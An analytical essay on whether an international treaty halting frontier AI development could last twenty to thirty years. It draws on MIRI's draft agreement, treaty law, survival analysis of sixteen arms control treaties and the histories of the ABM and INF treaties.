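# Could an international halt on frontier AI last for decades?

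## What a halt of twenty to thirty years would ask of states

An international halt on frontier AI would be an agreement among states to stop advancing the most capable general-purpose AI systems, while leaving existing systems and narrow ones, such as tools for medical diagnosis, in use. "Frontier AI" covers both the most capable systems at a given time and the work to surpass them. The aim is to prevent the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to build it safely. No such halt exists, but several groups have proposed one, and some of their plans would need governments to maintain it for twenty or thirty years. Whether states could keep such an agreement for that long is a separate question from whether they should make it or where its technical limits should lie.

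### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed example of such a treaty. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of the dangers of ASI. In the draft treaty, the United States and China lead a coalition that other states join over time. The coalition bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training measures the scale of an AI system. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Better algorithms can make up for less computing power, so the treaty restricts research into more efficient training methods. It also restricts research into faster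 AI chips and research that would make cheating harder to detect. The treaty would last indefinitely, though a party may leave on twelve months' notice.

The ceiling is lower than the amount of compute developers have already used to train some models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft mentions an estimate that about thirty models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train another like them from scratch.

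Much of the work would begin after states signed the agreement. They would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities monitored by an international technical body. The unit is based on a common Nvidia AI chip, and a cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025. A laboratory in Ohio planning a mid-sized training run would have to report its code and data and wait for both American and Chinese inspectors to approve. Each government would also run a domestic agency to police research. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would make decisions by unanimous consensus, and a conference would review the agreement every three years, or eight times in 25 years.

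So the halt is more like running a customs service jointly with a rival than renouncing a weapon once, and somebody has to fund it every year. Scher and colleagues concede that it would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information through inspections and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Whichever government was in office would have to answer for these drawbacks, and it would struggle to show voters or a party congress that the halt had prevented a disaster.

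### Where the length comes from

MIRI has not calculated how many years a halt would need to last. Scher and colleagues would postpone ASI until safeguards exist, "potentially decades", because nobody knows how hard alignment is, that is, making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. An automated process creates a modern model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numerical weights, and no one can yet say with confidence why the model makes a particular choice. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher said that safe development might need a lot of time, though how much was unclear, and complained that plans to race ahead of China would leave only a couple of months. "Decades" reflects this uncertainty, so the halt could end early if alignment turned out to be easy, or it could need to last fifty years.

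*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the London campaign group ControlAI, is more definite. Its first phase consists of measures meant to prevent anyone from developing ASI for "at least 20 years". A second phase then builds international institutions to stop those controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry or rogue development. The plan therefore does not rely on the ban's design alone to make it last.

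The plans that need the longest halt depend on human biology. Some people who favor a halt doubt that today's researchers can solve alignment at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, has argued for using the time to make humans smarter. If this were done by selecting embryos or editing their genes, more money could not shorten the time the children need to grow up. Even if the technique were ready on the day the halt began, the first children would reach eighteen about nineteen years later and finish a doctorate at perhaps twenty-six or twenty-seven, and only then could they start on the problem. Developing the technique and doing the research would add more years, so thirty years may not be enough. If a method existed that worked on adults, the wait would be shorter.

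Some people who want to slow AI ask for less than this. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 in an essay called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look*. In the essay, companies in several countries are "scaling slowly and safely" toward superintelligence, so Semafor's description of the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research is a little misleading. Rodriguez and Cox, in their account of the scenario, describe a verified deal between the United States and China that bans runaway intelligence explosions (AI systems improving AI systems at accelerating speed) and leaves "a cautious decade" to solve alignment.

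The AI Futures plan, a slowdown to 2040, would give governments an end date and a stream of better AI systems along the way. MIRI's open-ended halt would give them neither, so even good evidence that states could sustain the AI Futures plan would not show that they could sustain MIRI's.

### What twenty-five years contain

A halt of twenty-five years, the middle of the range, would span six or seven American presidential elections and twelve or thirteen congressional ones, depending on the month it began. If it took effect in 2027, term limits would guarantee at least three presidents after Donald Trump by 2052.

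China has no comparable calendar, but it would almost certainly go through at least one succession during a twenty-five-year halt. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* gives Xi Jinping's age as 73 and Trump's as 80, with two years left in the White House. If the halt began now, Xi would be 98 when it ended. The same article reports that Trump told Xi in November 2026 that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Even if that is true, it covers only two of the twenty-five years.

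The past twenty-five years show how much politics can change during a halt of that length. Between December 2001 and December 2026, Americans voted in six presidential elections and thirteen congressional ones, and the White House changed party four times. China's leadership passed from Jiang Zemin to Hu Jintao to Xi Jinping. In December 2001 the United States was still a party to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and China had just joined the World Trade Organization. Officials who negotiated a halt in 2027 would mostly be retired or dead by 2052. A forty-five-year-old minister who had to defend it then would be about twenty today and would have had no part in choosing it.

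### How treaties begin and end in law

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out the general rules. China is a party. The United States signed it in 1970 and never ratified it, but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the convention.

A treaty normally becomes binding when it *enters into force*, not when states sign it. Its text sets the date or conditions for this, often ratification by a set number of states, sometimes including named ones. Until then, a signatory has only a duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A halt treaty could remain signed but not in force for years while development continued.

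*Withdrawal* means that one party leaves lawfully. Article 54 allows it in whatever way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. The MIRI draft has an exit clause, so Article 54 would govern withdrawal from it. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and a state that may leave must still give twelve months' notice. In 1997, North Korea announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that North Korea could not leave without the consent of every other party.

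*Suspension* means that a state stops carrying out its obligations without ending the treaty. Russia suspended New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, in February 2023. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the step legally invalid, but inspections did not resume.

Under Article 60, a *material breach* is either a repudiation that the convention does not allow or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may terminate or suspend the treaty. When a treaty has more parties, the others must agree unanimously to terminate it or expel the offender. But if the treaty is of a kind in which one party's breach radically changes the position of all the rest, any innocent party may suspend its own obligations. The drafters had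 disarmament in mind, and a halt on frontier AI closely fits the description. A single proven case of serious cheating could therefore give every other member a lawful reason to stop complying, though none would have to.

*Fundamental change of circumstances* (Article 62) offers only a narrow way out of a thirty-year commitment, even though much would change in that time. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. Hungary made this argument at the International Court of Justice to escape a 1977 treaty on building dams on the Danube, citing political upheaval, worse economics and new environmental knowledge. The court rejected it in its 1997 judgment in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project*, partly because the treaty had provisions for adapting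 to new knowledge. The MIRI draft has a procedure for updating its thresholds, so a government that wanted to leave an AI halt because the science had changed would face the same difficulty and would do better to use the exit clause.

All of this determines a treaty's *formal survival*, meaning whether it is still legally in force. *Effective survival* means that the states that matter still refrain from what it forbids. A treaty can have either one without the other. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention from its entry into force in 1975, yet ran a vast secret biological weapons program in violation of it. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) of 1979 never entered into force, but the United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to its limits until 1986. New START was a less clear case after its suspension. It remained formally in force and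 Russia said it would respect the numerical limits, but without inspections the United States had to rely on its own intelligence to check.

For an AI halt, effective survival is the kind that matters, and the standard is strict. A state that hid fifty missiles in violation of a nuclear treaty weakened the bargain, but the other side could respond. MIRI's premise is that ASI built anywhere threatens people everywhere. If that is right, a single completed secret project would defeat the agreement's purpose, however many years states had complied. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller or more gradual can tolerate more violations, and would call some halts successful that MIRI would call failures.

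### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Current arrangements are much slighter than any of this. In September 2026 the United States and China held what Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called their first AI dialogue. After Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House statement called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement called it an "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

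An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes both arrangements as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that help rivals communicate in a crisis, like the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963. Neither arrangement includes enforcement or verification, and neither would restrain AI development in either country. The analysis also finds little interest among the great powers in new arms control of any kind; New START expired in February.

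Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use their dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterward, he reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and added that this would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no written statement from the talks that included the understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. The Chinese account, reported in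 Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), described a broader and vaguer aim, with Xi calling for coordination to keep AI under human control.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on his return. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content or timing. Yet VOA reported that he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Some members of Congress want far more, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on ASI.

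MIRI proposes reaching a treaty in stages. In the first, countries jointly promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each tracks its own chips. The second adds secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations over verifiable limits come only after that. The incident channel corresponds to one part of the second stage, the secure channels. The two governments have announced neither advance notice of training runs nor talks on limits.

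The newest developments, from early December, do not change this assessment. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that American AI companies have agreed under a White House safety accord to have internal teams and outside auditors in place by December 31, and minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January 2027. These controls apply to companies that continue to build frontier systems. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use Britain's coming G20 presidency to secure an international AI safety "pact" at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. According to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, few people know what form the pact would take. Burnham wants common standards, and even those would require agreement from both Washington and Beijing.

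## How long arms control treaties have lasted

Arms control treaties are the closest evidence on how long a halt might last. The table lists sixteen. It counts years from the day a treaty legally took effect, and stops at 1 December 2026 for treaties still in force.

| Agreement | In force from | End or present status | Years | Stated reason for ending or exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (battleships, aircraft carriers) | 17 Aug 1923 | Ended 31 Dec 1936 | 13.4 | Japan gave notice, objecting to a lower limit than Britain and the United States had |
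| Antarctic Treaty (military activity in Antarctica) | 23 Jun 1961 | In force | 65.4 | – |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (all but underground nuclear tests) | 10 Oct 1963 | In force | 63.1 | – |
| Outer Space Treaty (weapons of mass destruction in orbit) | 10 Oct 1967 | In force | 59.1 | – |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 5 Mar 1970 | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 | 56.7 | North Korea cited American threats |
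| SALT I Interim Agreement (strategic missile launchers) | 3 Oct 1972 | Expired 3 Oct 1977 | 5.0 | Five-year term ran out |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 3 Oct 1972 | Ended 13 Jun 2002 | 29.7 | The United States left to build missile defenses |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 26 Mar 1975 | In force | 51.7 | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1 Jun 1988 | Ended 2 Aug 2019 | 31.2 | The United States left, citing Russian violations |
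| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | 9 Nov 1992 | In force on paper; Russia suspended it in Dec 2007 and left in Nov 2023 | 34.1 | Russia cited NATO enlargement |
| START I (strategic nuclear forces) | 5 Dec 1994 | Expired 5 Dec 2009 | 15.0 | Fifteen-year term ran out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 29 Apr 1997 | In force | 29.6 | – |
| Ottawa Convention (anti-personnel mines) | 1 Mar 1999 | In force; five states left in 2025–26 | 27.8 | The five cited the threat from Russia |
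| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 1 Jan 2002 | In force; the United States left in Nov 2020, Russia in Dec 2021 | 24.9 | The United States cited Russian violations; Russia cited the American exit |
| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) | 1 Jun 2003 | Ended 5 Feb 2011 | 7.7 | New START replaced it |
| New START (strategic nuclear forces) | 5 Feb 2011 | Expired 5 Feb 2026 | 15.0 | Term ran out after one extension |

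The US Congressional Research Service's catalogue *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) gives the same dates for the American exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, gives the same date for the start of the Antarctic Treaty. Some of these durations would be longer if counted from signature. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, more than three years before it took effect.

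Ten of the sixteen treaties have lasted more than twenty-five years, and Open Skies will reach twenty-five on 1 January 2027. Of the five that ended sooner, only the Washington treaty ended because a member gave notice. The other four were agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia with fixed terms, so they cannot show whether their members would have kept them for twenty-five years.

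The table shows how long each treaty formally survived, which overstates how long some were effective. Russia stopped carrying out the CFE Treaty after fifteen years, although limiting Soviet and then Russian forces was much of its purpose. The two most important members of Open Skies left within thirteen months of each other. The total for the Biological Weapons Convention includes the years when the Soviet Union was violating it.

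### From a record to a probability

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long things last, such as how long patients live after surgery or how long machine parts work before failing. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which for treaties is the chance that one in force at the start of a year ends during that year. Legal scholars already apply survival analysis to agreements. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, for example, compares how long two legal forms of American agreement last.

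In the simplest version the hazard, *h*, is the same every year. A treaty then gets through one year with probability 1 − *h* and through *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^*t*. When *h* is small, this is very close to

S(t) = e^(−ht)

where S(t) is the probability that the treaty is still in force after *t* years. With a hazard of 1% a year, for instance, S(25) is e^(−0.25), or 78%.

The formula can also be used to find the hazard required for a given chance of survival. For a 90% chance of lasting twenty-five years, a halt would need a hazard of no more than about 0.4% a year. For an even chance, the limit is about 2.7%. The first figure is demanding, because it means that only about one in 240 such treaties would end in a typical year.

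The estimate of a constant hazard is the number of treaties that ended divided by the total number of years that treaties were in force. That total must include the years of treaties that are still in force. The Antarctic Treaty, for example, has lasted 65 years so far, which is evidence of a low hazard even though nobody knows how long it will last. Statisticians call such cases *censored* because the record stops before any ending is observed.

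Leaving out the treaties still in force greatly understates how long treaties last. The seven treaties in the table that have legally ended lasted a combined 117 years, which gives a hazard of 6% a year and a 22% chance of lasting twenty-five years. Adding the nine still in force brings the total to 529 treaty-years with the same seven endings, which lowers the hazard to 1.3% a year and raises the chance of lasting twenty-five years to 72%.

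### What two treaties can show

The ABM and INF treaties look like good models for a halt because each was meant to bind two rival superpowers indefinitely. Both ended, and their lifespans add up to about 61 years, so the estimated rate of ending is 2/61, or 3.3% a year. If that rate is constant, a similar treaty has a 44% chance of lasting twenty-five years.

Both treaties lasted at least twenty-five years, although the estimate gives each only a 44% chance of doing so. That outcome is consistent with the estimate, since two such treaties would both last that long about 19% of the time. But the 44% figure is based on only two endings in 61 years. A standard 95% confidence interval for the annual risk of a treaty ending runs from about 0.4% to 9%, which puts the chance of lasting at least twenty-five years anywhere between 90% and 10%.

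The hazard may also not be constant. A constant hazard means that a treaty still in force is as likely to end in its thirtieth year as in its second, so lifetimes should vary widely. But the ABM Treaty ended after 29.7 years and the INF Treaty after 31.2. With a constant hazard of 3.3% a year, two treaties would end at ages that close together only about 5% of the time. Perhaps such treaties are fairly safe while the people and the military balance that produced them are still in place, and become fragile later. If so, the formula overstates the risk in the first twenty-five years and understates it in the next ten. The similar ages could also be a coincidence, and a pattern noticed after the fact in two cases can't settle the question.

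### How often states leave treaties

Larger samples measure something slightly different. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, made the first comprehensive count of exits from multilateral treaties, using the records of the United Nations and other bodies that keep treaty registers. Between 1945 and 2004, states left such treaties 1,547 times and ratified them 32,021 times. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5%) had at least one exit. Exits were therefore uncommon, but from 1975 onward they still averaged one every ten days.

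Older treaties had lost members more often. Of the 265 concluded in the first five years after the war, 37, or 14%, had seen at least one exit. But older treaties had also had more time to lose members. When the count ended in 2004, a treaty from 1947 had had 57 years in which a member could leave, and a treaty from 2000 only four, so more of the older ones would have lost a member even if age made no difference. The figures therefore do not establish Helfer's suggestion that treaties may have an average shelf life. If the chance of a first exit were the same every year, 14% over 57 years would mean about 0.26% a year.

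That figure looks almost low enough for a halt, but it leaves out the treaties most like one. Helfer excluded bilateral treaties, partly because one party's exit ends the whole agreement and partly because the UN's records of them are less complete. He also excluded treaties with no exit clause. The rest cover everything from labor standards to copyright, and some of the exits were just foreign ministries withdrawing from obsolete agreements. The count gives the American exit from the ABM Treaty no more weight than one of these withdrawals.

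Counts of treaty exits depend heavily on definitions. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* found 572 exits against 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. That is fewer than one exit per hundred ratifications, while Helfer's figures give nearly five. Part of the reason is that Schmidt counted only unilateral exits, in which one state leaves while the others remain bound, and excluded coordinated ones. Bang-Jensen's *Principled and Pragmatic Exit* covered a longer period, 1919 to 2019, and identified more than 4,800 withdrawals. It found that states leave economic, labor and environmental treaties more often than security agreements, which is mildly encouraging for a halt. The countries that leave most often include Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which cooperate a great deal and so keep their treaty lists up to date.

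These exits come in clusters. The exits in Bang-Jensen's data peak during global upheavals such as decolonization and the end of the Cold War. Of the 572 in Schmidt's data, 350 followed an earlier exit from the same treaty.

### When every important member has to stay

Most multilateral treaties can survive the loss of a member, but a halt on frontier AI might not. If several states could each build ASI on their own, the halt would last only as long as all of them complied.

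Suppose each indispensable state has a 1% chance of leaving in any year, and that their decisions are independent. A given state then has a 78% chance of staying for twenty-five years, which sounds good. But the chance that *n* states all stay is 0.99^(25*n*):

| Indispensable states | Chance that all stay for 25 years |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 10 | 8% |

For ten such states to have a 90% chance of staying together for twenty-five years, each one's chance of leaving in a given year would have to be about 0.04%, or one exit in some 2,400 years. For two states the figure is about 0.2%, or one exit in 475 years. These are extraordinary standards for any government, so the number of indispensable members matters at least as much as how committed each of them is. That number can change over time. A halt might start with only the United States and China as indispensable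 members and acquire more as computing power spreads.

Exits from a treaty are not independent of one another, as the Ottawa Convention on antipersonnel mines shows. It had more than 160 members, and none had left in a quarter of a century. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then completed their withdrawals in December 2025, with Finland and Poland due to follow, the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania left on 27 December (Brussels Signal, 2025), Finland on 10 January (Ukrinform, *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*, 2026) and Poland on 20 February (Arab News, *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*, 2026). All five border Russia and gave it as their reason for leaving.

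Shared causes of this kind make it more likely that every state stays, as long as each state's own risk is unchanged. Suppose that half of each state's 1% annual risk comes from shocks that would drive every member out together, and half from its own domestic politics. Ten states then face a combined annual risk of 0.5% from the common shocks and about 5% from the separate ones, and their chance of all staying for twenty-five years rises from 8% to about 25%. If all the risk came from common shocks, the chance would be 78% for any number of states, because any shock that drove one out would drive them all out. But a halt's members are likely to share the shocks that raise everyone's risk above 1%, such as a war between great powers or evidence that somebody is cheating.

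Contagion, where one state's exit makes the others more likely to leave, can prevent a treaty from continuing with fewer members, though it does not make the first exit happen any sooner. It could therefore decide whether a halt survives the loss of a minor member, but it makes no difference if the halt would fail at the first important exit anyway.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* applies survival analysis to withdrawals between 1815 and 2014 and finds that the departure of a single member generally does not affect an international organization's survival. The risk rises with the share of members that leave. Even the loss of a regional hegemon is associated with survival, and many hegemons later return, often after reforms. The Ottawa Convention also continues without its five former members, since Portugal can do without mines even if Poland lays them. But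 if MIRI is right about ASI, a halt could not rely on the United States or China leaving and then returning after reforms, because the harm might already have happened.

### Which design features go with a long life

*The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Denver, directly examines what makes arms control agreements last. It covers the 29 agreements that had entered into force from a list of 48 compiled by the political scientist Sarah Kreps. It records whether each one has a dispute-settlement body, verification provisions, at least one nuclear-armed member, and arrangements for transferring technology. It classifies an agreement as long-lived if it lasted more than 24 years.

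Budlong used qualitative comparative analysis, which groups cases by their combination of features and checks which combinations go with the outcome. A feature is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs with it. Budlong reports that a nuclear-armed member and the absence of technology transfer were both necessary for a treaty to last a long time. A dispute settlement body and, more surprisingly, the absence of verification were each sufficient but not necessary.

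The sample can hardly support findings this strong. Twenty-three of the 29 agreements had a nuclear-armed member, and only two transferred technology: a US–Soviet agreement on a hotline and a 1994 deal over Ukraine's nuclear material. Nearly any group of these agreements, long-lived or not, would therefore mostly have a nuclear-armed member and no technology transfer. The finding on verification probably reflects differences in what the agreements required. The 17 without verification include the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, two voluntary groups of exporting countries that had lasted 47 and 46 years by then. Membership in these groups requires far less than a treaty that limits a rival's missiles. Most of the agreements with verification were between Washington and Moscow, where the stakes were higher and neither side trusted the other. The finding is therefore little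 reason to expect a halt to last longer without inspections.

The thesis codes agreements younger than 24 years as short, even though they had not existed long enough to count as long. Survival analysis would have treated them as censored, and Budlong recommends a hazard model for future work. The thesis also treats an agreement as still in force if another one replaced it. By that rule START I, which expired after fifteen years, still counted as in force in 2021 because New START had replaced it, but it no longer does. The study does not account for compliance, so an agreement that everyone ignored could still count as a success.

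The result on dispute settlement holds up best because another study gives it some support. Bang-Jensen used machine learning to label the text of a large number of treaties and found that provisions for resolving disputes may lower the risk of exit. She also found that precise rules and the delegation of authority to outside bodies raise it. The MIRI draft relies on both, with exact compute thresholds and an international inspectorate. It needs them, since states would find a vague ban without inspections easier to stay in mainly because they could evade it more easily.

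### Choosing what to compare a halt with

All these estimates depend on which past treaties one regards as similar to a halt, a choice that statisticians call the *reference class*. The same sixteen treaties give very different answers:

| Treaties and method of counting | Endings | Treaty-years | Hazard per year | Chance of lasting 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen, legal endings | 7 | 529 | 1.3% | 72% |
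| Six between Washington and Moscow, all endings | 6 | 104 | 5.8% | 24% |
| The same six, with replaced treaties censored | 3 | 104 | 2.9% | 48% |
| Ten multilateral, legal endings | 1 | 426 | 0.2% | 94% |
| The same ten, with CFE and Open Skies ending when Russia and the United States, respectively, stopped taking part | 3 | 401 | 0.7% | 83% |

The biggest difference in how long treaties have lasted is between bilateral and multilateral ones. Multilateral treaties have lasted longer, partly because, legally, one withdrawal ends a treaty between two states but leaves a treaty among a hundred in force. A halt on frontier AI that depended on two rivals would be close to a bilateral treaty in this respect. Even with a hundred members, it might end if one of the two rivals withdrew.

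The second and third rows differ in how they treat replacement. SALT I, START I and SORT all gave way to further agreements or negotiations, so they can be seen as parts of a single effort to limit strategic weapons that ran, with legal gaps, from 1972 until 2026. Counting each of them as a failure exaggerates how often the two powers gave up on restraint. But fourteen months passed between the end of START I and the start of New START, and a gap that was tolerable for missile limits might be fatal to a ban on training runs.

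A treaty can also end because it has achieved its purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, separates such exits from those that happen because a member wants to leave anyway. If researchers solved alignment after fifteen years and governments then lifted the halt, it would count as a censored case, not a failure. History offers little help in estimating how often that happens, since none of the seven endings in the table came about because the treaty's problem had gone away.

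Selection also distorts the record, mostly by making treaties look more durable than they are. The record leaves out treaties that never took effect, and 19 of the 48 agreements on Kreps's list, about two in five, had not entered into force. The best-known example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and only 35 had done so almost thirty years after it opened for signature, according to the Congressional Research Service.

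States also choose which restraints to accept. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe*, argues that most agreements limiting conventional weapons preserve the status quo to everyone's benefit, and that states do not make large cuts while a rival stays strong if they have any alternative. Treaties that forbid what nobody much wanted to do will tend to last, so even a long list of them is little evidence about how long a treaty would last if it forbade something governments and companies badly want. Picking examples from memory creates the opposite bias, toward treaties that collapsed, because people remember treaties like the ABM and INF treaties largely for how they ended.

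The MIRI draft depends above all on two rival powers, has no expiry date and lets either leave after giving notice. In the table, only the ABM and INF treaties share all three features. Each lasted about thirty years, longer than most plans for a halt require, and each ended when the United States used its right to leave.

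## How the ABM and INF treaties ended

The United States left the ABM Treaty when its relations with Moscow were better than they had been for decades, and the INF Treaty when they were about as bad as at any time since the Cold War. Both times, missiles in countries outside the treaty were a major reason for leaving.

### The bargain of mutual vulnerability

By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Both were developing interceptors to shoot down incoming warheads. These defenses could make war more likely, because a country that struck first might destroy most of its enemy's missiles and hope to shoot down the few that survived. The enemy, fearing this, would build more missiles.

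The ABM Treaty of 1972 tried to prevent this by keeping both populations exposed to attack. It banned any nationwide missile defense and, after a 1974 amendment, allowed each side one site with at most 100 interceptors. In its analysis of the treaty, the State Department explained that effective limits on defenses would help curb competition in offensive arms. The treaty had no end date, but the parties could adapt it. They could propose amendments, and a joint commission had to consider changes in the strategic situation, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit.

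The ABM Treaty came under strain in the 1980s, but neither side withdrew. Ronald Reagan began a large missile defense program, and in 1985 his officials claimed that the treaty allowed tests they had previously thought it banned. The Soviet Union built a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty, admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

### Failed repairs in the 1990s

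When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, it was no longer clear who the other party to the ABM Treaty was. In early 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, proposed that Russia and the United States build a global missile defense together. This would have replaced mutual vulnerability with a shared defense, but the Clinton administration dropped the talks.

The Clinton administration tried to repair the ABM Treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), an agreement of September 1997 named Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan as the Soviet Union's successors. Other agreements distinguished defenses against long-range missiles, which the treaty limited, from defenses against shorter-range missiles, which it did not. Clinton planned to submit these agreements to the Senate as amendments once the Russian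 parliament had approved START II, a 1993 treaty on deep cuts in strategic warheads.

President Clinton never submitted the 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty to the Senate. Treaty amendments need a two-thirds vote there, and Republicans held the majority. Some of them argued that the treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved, and a vote against the succession agreement would have strengthened their case. When Russia approved START II in 2000, it insisted that the United States approve the 1997 agreements before START II could take effect. The United States never approved them, and START II never took effect.

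Meanwhile, the threat that most worried Congress had changed. In July 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld, later George W. Bush's defense secretary, concluded that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to hit the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. Six weeks later, North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 made it American policy to deploy a national missile defense as soon as the technology allowed, and the Senate passed its version 97 to 3.

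Conservative campaigners had wanted to end the ABM treaty well before North Korea's rocket launch gave them a much stronger argument. In the Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, a speaker traces the think tank's work on missile defense to the early 1980s and recalls that in 1995 its study group recommended overturning the treaty. By 2000, the Congressional Research Service was describing one position in the debate as holding that the United States should deploy whatever defenses it needed, even if it had to abandon the treaty.

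Clinton tried once more, asking Russia to accept an amendment that would let the United States put 100 interceptors in Alaska to stop a small attack. Russia refused, having warned in 1999 that the ABM and START treaties were "two component parts of one whole". Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, promised to block any amendment that Clinton negotiated. Two of the first three interception tests failed, and in September 2000 Clinton left the decision on deployment to his successor.

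### Bush's notice and Russia's muted reply

As a candidate, Bush had said he would withdraw from the ABM treaty if Russia would not agree to changes. In office he proposed that the two countries leave together, but Vladimir Putin declined. In October 2001 the Pentagon postponed several tests because they might have violated the treaty. On 13 December, Bush gave notice of withdrawal.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints President Bush's remarks and the formal notes to the four Soviet successor states. Bush argued that the treaty "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and rogue states. The exit clause required the United States to name the extraordinary events that had jeopardized its supreme interests. In the notes, it cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction to "a number of state and non-state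 entities" and the ballistic missiles that several states were developing. The notes contain no accusation against Russia and mention the new, cooperative relationship with it as background.

The September 11 attacks made withdrawal from the ABM Treaty easier to defend politically, although the hijackers had used airliners, not missiles, and Bush's plans predated the attacks. The more direct trigger was a testing program that had reached the treaty's limits. The underlying change took place over the previous decade, as Russia lost the power to punish the United States for leaving and smaller states acquired missiles that the treaty did not address. Leaving was legally simple. The United States gave six months' notice, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

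Putin had responded on the day Bush gave notice, in a statement circulated in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001). He called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia, which had long been able to overcome missile defenses, and he proposed cutting each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 strategic warheads. At the end of the year the two governments still disagreed about whether such cuts should be legally binding, according to *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, a review by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Bush had not wanted a treaty, but he agreed to one after Russia insisted, and the two presidents signed SORT three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended.

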